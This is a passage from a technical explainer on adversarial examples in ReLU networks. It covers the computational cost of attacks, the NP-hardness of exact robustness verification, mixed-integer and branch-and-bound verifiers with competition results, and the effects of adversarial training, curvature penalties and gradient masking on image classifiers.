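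| PGD, 10,000 restarts, one budget | 18 hours | 2 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 7 minutes |
| Region search, 3 starts | 150 hours | 18 minutes |

PGD has to run again for every budget, so five budgets take 90 hours, while the other attacks cover all budgets in one run. The region search uses up to 600,000 solver iterations per image, or more than a million passes, compared with about 9,800 for AutoAttack. That much extra computation is hard to justify on a network where the search gains nothing, but on the MNIST network it changed the conclusion.

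Like any attack, the search can miss adversarial examples, because one may exist in a region that it never visited.

### Why exact search is NP-hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact search is hard in general. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input with one forward pass, and it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. So no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

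The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and represents "not $c$" as $1-c$. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of a clause's three terms, a single unit tests the clause:

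$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

This is 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true. The network adds up the results, and the formula has a solution if some input of zeros and ones makes the total zero.

But a network's inputs can also take values in between. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true. The proof therefore needs a device that forces each input towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues use the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\epsilon)$ and require it to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. As written, this does not work, because the expression is zero for all the values in the middle, which therefore meet the requirement too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a condition that does work. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

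$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)=0$$

holds only at 0 and 1. In between, the left side is the distance from $x$ to the nearer end.

The two devices together give a network whose adversarial examples are the solutions of the formula. Let the margin be

$$m(x)=\sum_i\big(x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big)+\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)-\tfrac12 ,$$

and start from a grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 then covers all allowed images. If the formula has a solution, both sums are zero there and the margin is −0.5, so the network has an adversarial example.

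If the formula has no solution, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves the inputs by a total distance equal to the first sum. The rounded values break at least one clause, whose unit would output 1. Before rounding, that unit's output is smaller by at most the distance that its three inputs move. The two sums therefore add up to at least 1. An algorithm that always decided whether the grey image has an adversarial example would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

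Accepting an approximate answer does not help. An algorithm that only had to find a perturbation at most 1,000 times as long as the smallest one, whenever one exists, would still solve the puzzle, because if the formula has no solution, the network misclassifies no image.

Proving that a network is robust means proving that it has no adversarial example. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several versions of the question "is this network robust?" are co-NP-complete, so a "no" answer has a short proof, the adversarial example itself, but a "yes" answer probably does not in general. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If a network's only activation function is the identity, the problem is a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. The problem can be hard even with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026)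 stores all the variables of a formula in the base-4 digits of one input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and proves NP-hardness for inputs of this form.

### One binary variable per undecided unit

Exact methods replace the list of regions with a single problem in which the on and off states are unknowns. Suppose a unit's pre-activation $q$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for every allowed image. A binary variable $a$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, then describes its output $h$ exactly:

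$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge q,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le q-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=1$, the second and fourth conditions give $h=q$. If $a=0$, the first and third give $h=0$. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the smallest perturbation or the lowest margin is a mixed-integer linear program when perturbations are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

A unit needs a binary variable only if its state is undecided. If $l$ is positive, the unit is on for every allowed image, and if $u$ is negative, it is always off. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) replaces such units with linear ones before solving. In the two-input example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 around (1, 0.5) keeps both pre-activations above 0.3, so both units are always on and solving one linear program is enough. With a budget of 0.3, both pre-activations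 can fall to −0.1, so the program needs two binary variables. The difficulty of an exact search therefore depends on the network, the budget and the tightness of the bounds.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used tight bounds to make such a solver 100 to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier method at finding minimal perturbations. They were the first to determine the exact accuracy of an MNIST classifier under perturbations with $\ell_\infty$ norm at most 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

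### Branch and bound

Trying every combination of binary values would mean solving $2^k$ programs for $k$ undecided units. Branch and bound avoids most of them by first solving an easier problem. It lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that the output of each undecided unit may lie anywhere in a triangle:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge q,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(q-l)}{u-l}.$$

The relaxed problem is a linear program, and its lowest margin is never above the true one. If the relaxed margin is positive, no adversarial example exists and the search ends. If it is negative, the algorithm picks an undecided unit and splits the problem in two, one with the unit on and one with it off, each with tighter bounds.

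Take the point (0.2, 0.4) in the example, with the second class correct. The margin of this class is $0.5-h_1-2h_2$, and the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that brings it to zero is 0.225. Suppose the budget is 0.224, so that no adversarial example exists, but only just. Both units are undecided. The relaxed problem gives a lowest margin of −0.019, because it allows $h_1$ to be 0.023 at a point where the unit is really off. The algorithm now splits on $h_1$:

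- If $h_1$ is off, the lowest margin is 0.004, so this case contains no adversarial example.
- If $h_1$ is on, the two inputs must add up to at least 1. Within the budget this is possible only where $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, so $h_2$ is off and the margin is at least 0.452.

Two small problems have settled the question, although the example has four activation patterns.

Without splitting, the gap can be large. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the largest budget that relaxations could prove safe with the smallest at which PGD succeeded. The two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5 on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison used only ten images per dataset because the tightest relaxation was slow.

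Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published with their proof, postpones the splits. It extends the simplex method for linear programs and initially allows units to violate the ReLU rule. It repairs the violations one at a time and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Once it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

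The fastest current tools replace the linear programs with bound propagation. They bound each undecided unit above and below by a straight line and carry these linear bounds through the layers. A graphics processor can do this for many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions for such tools, also adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and includes the on and off decisions in the bounds.

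### What verifiers could settle by 2026

In 2017, exact verifiers worked on networks of a few hundred units. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex on a small MNIST network. The search started from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and used bisection to narrow down the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists, running the solver once per step.

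Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. Several of these tools settled many of the questions about the aircraft networks within seconds.

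The 2026 competition had 3,373 questions in its main track, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple makes it possible to compare the cost of finding adversarial examples with the cost of ruling them out. It runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness by bound propagation, without any splitting. The table compares it with the winner on six benchmarks:

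| Benchmark | Questions | Winner: counterexamples | SuperSimple: counterexamples | Winner: proofs | SuperSimple: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 29 | 29 | 121 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 38 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| Networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 11 | 11 | 27 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 | 34 | 50 | 31 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |

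On CIFAR-100, PGD found every counterexample that any tool found, so splitting contributed only proofs for these residual networks, which have up to 19 convolutional layers. The last column shows zero here because the benchmark's organisers had removed the images that simple bounds could settle. Nobody knows whether the 40 unsettled images have adversarial examples.

SoundnessBench, by contrast, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where PGD would have difficulty finding them. SuperSimple found none, while the winner found 45. The SAT ReLU networks encode random logic formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 instances, since individual problems in an NP-hard class can still be easy.

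A network's size alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The winner settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but some of these questions allowed only a single pixel to change. Much smaller networks were harder to verify when every pixel could change. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per question, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six seven-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, it proved 66.0% of the test images robust for one network and left 6.6% undecided; for a wider version, it proved 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be the more robust.

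The tools also sometimes give wrong answers. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, so the class of an image very close to the decision boundary can depend on which software evaluates the network.

### Why attacks are cheap although the problem is hard

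NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm works for every network, including those built from a logic formula. The gradient is almost useless in such a network. At the grey image, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5, so all the clause units are off and the gradient is the same for every formula with the same number of variables. FGSM lowers every pixel to zero, so it tests only the assignment in which all variables are false. An adversarial example may exist at only one of the $2^n$ corners, and the gradient at the grey image doesn't indicate which one.

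Ordinary training does not usually produce networks like this. The gradient at an image normally points towards a nearby decision boundary, and a typical budget reaches well past it. The attacker can then succeed at many points and needs to find only one, not necessarily the nearest. The gradient attacks on the small MNIST networks sometimes found perturbations 45% or 60% longer than the smallest one, but that matters only if the budget falls between the two lengths.

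The hard cases lie near that threshold. Katz and colleagues tested one aircraft network at five budgets around the same input:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Robust | 57 |
| 0.025 | Robust | 609 |
| 0.05 | Adversarial example | 24 |
| 0.075 | Adversarial example | 239 |
| 0.1 | Adversarial example | 135 |

The slowest of the five runs was the proof at 0.025, the largest budget at which the network was still robust. Proofs are short for small budgets because most units are decided, and for large budgets the solver can stop at the first adversarial example it finds. At another input, where the network was robust at all five budgets, the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 4 hours at 0.1.

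Training can unintentionally make adversarial examples harder to find. The $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network was not built from a formula, yet 10,000 restarts of PGD missed adversarial examples within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.0 for about half of the test images. Those examples were not hard to find in the theorem's sense, since a random search through at most a few thousand regions per image found them.

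## How training changes the cost of attack

Adversarial training runs an attack before every weight update, so reducing the attack's computation also reduces the computation needed for training. FGSM takes only one step, which is enough when the loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget. But training on FGSM images can destroy that linearity, and FGSM then fails to find adversarial examples that PGD still finds.

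### What each attack step costs the trainer

Counted in passes, adversarial training with $K$ steps of PGD takes $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed it for a small convolutional network on MNIST and found that an epoch takes about

$$5.4+2.65K\ \text{seconds}.$$

An attack step takes half as long as an ordinary update, partly because an attack needs derivatives with respect to the input only. For each layer, the backward pass of a weight update does two multiplications, one for the layer's input and one for its weights, and an attack can skip the one for the weights. An epoch with one attack step took 7.8 seconds, but an epoch with 40 steps took 110.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as ordinary training.

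Researchers have tried to save computation in several ways. Johnson and Rim mention methods that update both the perturbation and the weights with the same backward pass. Others take a single attack step from a random starting point, or replace some or all of the attack with a penalty on the local shape of the loss.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with each attack. The last two rows give the average length of the perturbation that the attack needed, relative to the length of the image:

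| Test | Trained with PGD | Trained with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD | 71.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| Carlini and Wagner perturbation | 0.129 | 0.016 |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but DeepFool fooled it with perturbations an eighth as long as those needed to fool the PGD-trained network. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) write that with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the network becomes perfectly accurate under the one-step attack and loses all its accuracy under attacks with more steps within a few weight updates.

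An FGSM step can lower the loss of a ReLU network only by crossing kinks where the slope of the loss drops, because the loss rises at the start of the step and its slope never falls inside a linear region. These drops do not appear in the pointwise Hessian, which never has negative eigenvalues.

Huang and colleagues therefore measured curvature as the change in the gradient over the whole FGSM step. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD rose at first, then collapsed just as this measure surged. During PGD training the measure stayed small. Curvature could plausibly have caused the collapse, although the timing alone does not prove it. If the gradient keeps the same signs along the step, FGSM and PGD reach the same image, so both kinds of training use the same data. Once the signs change, FGSM's images are no longer the hardest ones within the budget.

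According to earlier work that Zhong and colleagues cite, the FGSM step can have the right direction but the wrong length. In that case, the network correctly classifies the image at the end of the step but misclassifies an image partway along it. Trying a few shorter steps in the same direction would reveal such errors, and each try requires one forward pass.

### Penalties on departures from linearity

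A trainer can try to keep the loss nearly linear by adding a penalty. Write $g(x)$ for the input gradient and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty. Curvature regularisation, or CURE, the 2018 method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|g(x+hz)-g(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of $\mathrm{sign}(g(x))$ and $h$ is the distance between the two points. The method of Huang and colleagues compares the gradients at the two ends of the FGSM step $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g(x))$:

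$$L(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

Both methods compare gradients over a similar distance on CIFAR-10, but CURE trains on the clean image, while the newer method trains on the FGSM image. On MNIST, networks trained with CURE were clearly less robust than those trained with PGD or the newer method under every attack Huang and colleagues tried.

Qin and colleagues introduced local linearity regularisation in 2019. It uses the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget,

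$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g(x)^{\top}\delta\big|,$$

and minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(x)+\mu\,\big|g(x)^{\top}\delta^*\big|,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest error and $\mu$ is a second weight. Finding $\delta^*$ still takes an iterative search, but the aim is to need fewer steps than PGD training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment, or GradAlign, from 2020, adds a penalty to FGSM training that depends only on the gradient's direction:

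$$\lambda\Big(1-\mathrm{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(g(x),\,g(x+\eta)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

In the two-input example, take the point (1, 0.5) with the first class correct and a budget of 0.3. FGSM moves it to (0.7, 0.8), across the kink, and the loss gradient changes from (−0.81, 0.27) to (−0.5, −0.5). Before weighting, the penalties are:

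| Penalty | Second point | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, over the length of the FGSM step | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.69 |
| Huang and colleagues | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.83 |
| Local linearity, $\gamma$ | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.135 |
| GradAlign | any point in the top triangle | 0.55 |
| GradAlign | any point in the right-hand triangle | 0 |

The pointwise Hessian at (1, 0.5) describes only the curvature of the softmax, so it misses the kink. It predicts a gradient of (−1.51, 0.50) at the FGSM image, almost twice as long as the gradient at (1, 0.5) and in exactly the same direction, but the kink turns the gradient by 63 degrees. All four penalties therefore compare points a finite distance apart. A penalty on the exact Hessian would also encourage confident predictions, since larger logits can shrink the Hessian without moving the decision boundary.

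Finite differences are also limited because software that differentiates a gradient difference with respect to the weights treats the on and off states at both points as constants. The resulting weight updates account for how the weights affect the size of the jumps, but not the position of the kinks. Local linearity regularisation is partly an exception, because it also uses the loss at the second point, which depends on where the kinks lie.

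These penalties also save less time than the reduction in passes would suggest. Huang and colleagues count three forward and backward passes for their method, compared with 20 for PGD training. But their method only halved the time for 50 epochs, from 214 minutes to 106 for the 18-layer network and from 375 to 187 for a 34-layer one. This is probably partly because differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights requires a second backward pass through the first.

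On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were more accurate than PGD-trained ones under FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack also needed larger perturbations to fool the new networks, which makes it less likely that the penalty just made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. The tests did not include AutoAttack.

### Training without input gradients

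All of these methods differentiate the loss with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim avoid this by using what the ReLUs do during the forward pass. If $z_l$ is the vector of pre-activations in layer $l$, the ReLUs change it by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_l)-z_l$, which cancels its negative entries. The method passes this correction through the remaining layers $A_{l+1},\dots,A_L$ with their ReLUs left out:

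$$\phi_l=A_L\cdots A_{l+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_l)-z_l\big).$$

The result is a vector with one entry per class. During training, the method multiplies each $\phi_l$ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the products to the logits, and penalises the network if this changes its prediction much.

The theory behind the method treats each ReLU layer as the matrix $I-v_lv_l^{\top}$, where $v_l$ is the unit vector in the direction of the correction. For a fixed $v_l$, the layer differs from a purely linear one only along $v_l$. Multiplying the correction by the transposed weight matrices of the earlier layers gives a direction in the input space, much as a backward pass would with every ReLU active.

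On the MNIST network, each image had seven such directions. When Johnson and Rim removed the components along them from AutoAttack's perturbations, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the components along seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from a small set of directions that depends on the image but not on its correct class.

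An epoch took 12.7 seconds, as long as PGD training with about 2.8 steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, for $\ell_2$ budgets relative to the length of the image:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.05 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.10 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
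| 0.15 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02. But the undefended network also keeps 98.63% accuracy at that budget, so the methods are hard to distinguish there. At larger budgets, three-step PGD training gives better results in about the same time. The new method does improve robustness, and it shows no obvious sign of gradient masking, since images that fooled the undefended network were less effective against the defended one than images made with the defended network's own gradients.

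Johnson and Rim attribute the weaker results at large budgets to units that switch on or off between the original input and the perturbed one. Another limitation is that the penalty depends on how much the ReLUs alter the signal, which can be very different from how sensitive the network is. In the two-input example, both hidden units are on at (1, 0.5), so the ReLUs change nothing and $\phi_l$ contains only the constants of the output layer. Yet the margin is steeper in that region than in any other.

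### Kinks in the weight space

Adversarial training also makes the weights harder to optimise. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the maximum over perturbations in the training objective. A tiny change in the weights can make a very different perturbation the worst one, so the gradient with respect to the weights jumps, which the paper calls gradient scattering.

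The slope of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights can jump even in a model without ReLUs. Take one weight $\theta$, an input of 1 and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. If the attacker may change the input by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst input is $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative. The slope therefore jumps at $\theta=0$, from 0.2 to 0.8 with $\varepsilon=0.6$ and from −0.1 to 1.1 with $\varepsilon=1.2$. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, the loss falls as $\theta$ approaches zero from either side, so the best weight is zero and the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with more classes also ignore their input if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

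For smooth networks, they bound the change in the weight gradient of the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$ by

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

Here $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the weight gradient of the ordinary loss can change with the weights and with the input. The last term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. A ReLU network also has kinks of its own, so its bound has two more constants:

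$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}+D_{\theta\theta}+D_{\theta x}.$$

$D_{\theta\theta}$ is the largest jump when the weights cross a kink, and $D_{\theta x}$ is the largest when the input does.

The optimiser may therefore never settle. For smooth networks, the probability that the gradient is longer than $c\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ late in training is below $4/(c^2-2c+4)$ for any $c$ of at least 2. The bound is one third for $c=4$ and about 5% for $c=10$. Without an attack, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the gradient has to vanish. For ReLU networks, the theorem replaces $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ with $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}+\tfrac12D_{\theta\theta}+\tfrac12D_{\theta x}$, so it no longer guarantees that the gradient vanishes, even in ordinary training.

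In the experiments, ordinary training of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 ended with gradients close to zero, so the two extra constants probably matter less in practice than the attack. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller at the start of training, when the network had trouble leaving its initial state, and larger at the end. The largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian also grew with the budget. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights slightly in opposite directions along the leading eigenvector, the perturbations PGD found were much less similar to each other than when they moved the weights along a random direction. This supports their explanation that the jumps come from sudden changes in the worst perturbation.

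The remedy is to start training with a budget of zero and raise it gradually to the full value, which requires no extra computation. On the 18-layer network, this lowered the error rate under APGD with the cross-entropy loss from 57.26% to 55.69%. On a VGG network, it mainly helped on clean images, where the error fell from 28.25% to 23.56%.

On MNIST, adversarial training also seems to have made the networks harder to attack with gradients. With a constant budget of 0.4, the error rate was 10.86% under 100 steps of PGD but 19.58% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Gradual budgets lowered both error rates, but the rate under Square Attack was still higher.

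### One-step training against sparse attacks

A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Zhong and colleagues studied one-step training against such attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, which they tested with attacks that changed at most 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with 20 attack steps and zero after training with one.

Here the one-step attack failed because it chose the wrong pixels, not because its step was the wrong length. The network trained on this attack classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images with the full one-step perturbation. With only part of the perturbation, its accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so changing the brightness of the chosen pixels could not fix the attack. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. GradAlign and other remedies for $\ell_\infty$ training did not solve the problem.

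Zhong and colleagues extend the gradient-scattering analysis to explain this. Their bound contains the distance between the worst perturbations before and after a small change in the weights, along with similar constants for ReLU networks. With common CIFAR-10 budgets, two sparse perturbations that each change 360 values can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 6.9 for an $\ell_1$ budget of 24, 3.5 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 1.0 for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The bound therefore allows much larger jumps in the weight gradient under sparse attacks.

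An upper bound cannot prove that the jumps are large, and this one includes a term that remains even without an attack. The measurements are better evidence. The largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian were higher for the sparse attack than for the other three, even when that attack could change only one pixel.

The remedy smooths the training objective by mixing the loss on clean and attacked images and by replacing the fixed labels with soft ones based on the network's own predictions. In theory, soft labels limit how fast the loss changes, and the mixed loss reduces the jumps in the loss gradient. Smaller gradient jumps are not enough by themselves, since the mixed loss alone gave a robust accuracy of only 2.6%, while one kind of soft label alone gave 29.3%.

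With both changes and random noise added to the training images, one-step training reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, and 20-step training reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes.

### Whether a flatter loss means more robustness

The definition of $\gamma(x)$ leads directly to a bound on what an attack can achieve:

$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\big|g(x)^{\top}\delta\big|+\gamma(x).$$

In the two-input example, the loss at (1, 0.5) is 0.313. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the other two terms are at most 0.108 and 0.017, so the loss is at most 0.438. This is below log 2, so no attack within that budget can succeed. With a budget of 0.3, the terms are 0.323 and 0.135, and the bound is 0.771, which is above log 2 and so does not rule out an attack. For a large network, even the first result would not be a proof, because the search used to compute $\gamma$ can miss the worst point.

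A small $\gamma$ makes a network easier to test but does not by itself make it more robust. If the loss is nearly linear, FGSM comes close to the worst perturbation, so an evaluator can rely on this single-step attack. But a linear classifier's logits have no kinks, and a single FGSM step can still fool it. To resist the attack, a network also needs a gradient that is small relative to its margin.

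Even a small $\gamma$ and a short gradient can mislead if they come from overconfidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study flatness with respect to the weights $w$ of the last layer. Let $\varphi$ be the vector of values that enters this layer. Their measure of sharpness for one image is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\Big(\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)\Big)\,\|\varphi\|^2 .$$

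The middle factor is the trace of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, the matrix that also determines the input Hessian inside a region. This factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

Walter and colleagues proved that low sharpness limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. They tested this by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and running a 25-step attack with a small $\ell_2$ budget on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. With larger factors, the loss of most images hardly rose. For one image and a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply. But this rescaling does not move the decision boundary, apart from the effect of any constant terms in the last layer.

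They also measured sharpness along a PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. It rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Adversarial examples can therefore lie in flatter places than the original images. A low $\kappa$ means only that the loss will not change much nearby, so for an adversarial example the prediction stays wrong.

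### Classifiers trained by reinforcement

Training can also make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing adversarial examples. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a class for each image and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. Half of the guesses are uniformly random. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network in per cent:

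| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74 | 88.50 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 15.42 | 16.71 |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 5.81 | 8.29 |

The PGD result alone was a warning sign of gradient masking, because the attack failed even with an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0, 14 times the standard value for CIFAR-10. The last row confirms that the adversarial examples still exist, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

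They found that successive attack gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and −0.2 on the reinforcement-trained one, where the gradients were also about a sixth as long. A negative cosine means the gradient partly reverses from one step to the next, which could happen if a fixed step kept jumping across the same kinks. Zou and colleagues attribute APGD's success to an adaptive loss, but this version of APGD keeps the cross-entropy loss and adapts the step size, so the unstable gradients may have hindered mainly attacks with a fixed step size.

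It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from reinforcement. With these rewards, a correct guess produces exactly the usual cross-entropy update and a wrong guess produces none. A network that is certain of the right class guesses it 55% of the time, so 2,000 epochs of training include up to 1,100 epochs' worth of cross-entropy updates, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. A control network trained in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs or more would show whether longer training alone has the same effect.

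Zou and colleagues also combined both kinds of training with one-step adversarial training. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, accuracy was 36.27% with reinforcement and 24.87% without it. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network reduced accuracy to 30.88% and 9.53%, respectively, so masked gradients do not explain all of the improvement. But reinforcement training took about 300 minutes instead of 20. By Johnson and Rim's timings, a fifteenfold increase in training time would be enough for PGD training with about 28 steps per update, which the experiment did not include.

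## Smooth activations and discrete inputs

Many newer networks use activation functions without a kink. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain attention and layer normalisation, which are not piecewise linear. The logits of such networks curve almost everywhere, so the input Hessian reflects the curvature of the network as well as that of the loss. Text adds a complication, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount.

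### The term that ReLU networks lack

The input Hessian of a ReLU network lacks the term with the second derivatives of the logits. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive these second derivatives for networks of any depth with a smooth activation function $\sigma$. Written as a sum over all hidden units $u$, their formula is

$$\nabla_x^2z_i=\sum_u\sigma''(q_u)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_u}\,v_uv_u^{\top},$$

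where $q_u$ is the unit's pre-activation, $h_u$ is its output and $v_u$ is the gradient of $q_u$ with respect to the input.

Each unit adds a rank-one matrix, so the Hessian's rank can be as high as the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,072, compared with at most 9 for a ReLU network. A unit's contribution is negative if its curvature and its influence on the logit have opposite signs, so the Hessian of the loss can also have negative eigenvalues.

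### How a kink becomes a band

The parameter $\alpha$ of the softplus function, which some attacks substitute for the ReLU in the backward pass, sets how sharply the function bends. Its second derivative is

$$s''(t)=\frac{\alpha e^{-\alpha t}}{(1+e^{-\alpha t})^2},$$

which peaks at $\alpha/4$ where $t=0$. The area under it is always 1, because the slope rises from 0 to 1 however sharp the bend is. The table measures the width of the band by the distance over which the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

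| Sharpness $\alpha$ | Largest difference from ReLU | Width of band | Curvature at $t=0$ | Curvature at $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.44 | 2.5 | 1.97 |
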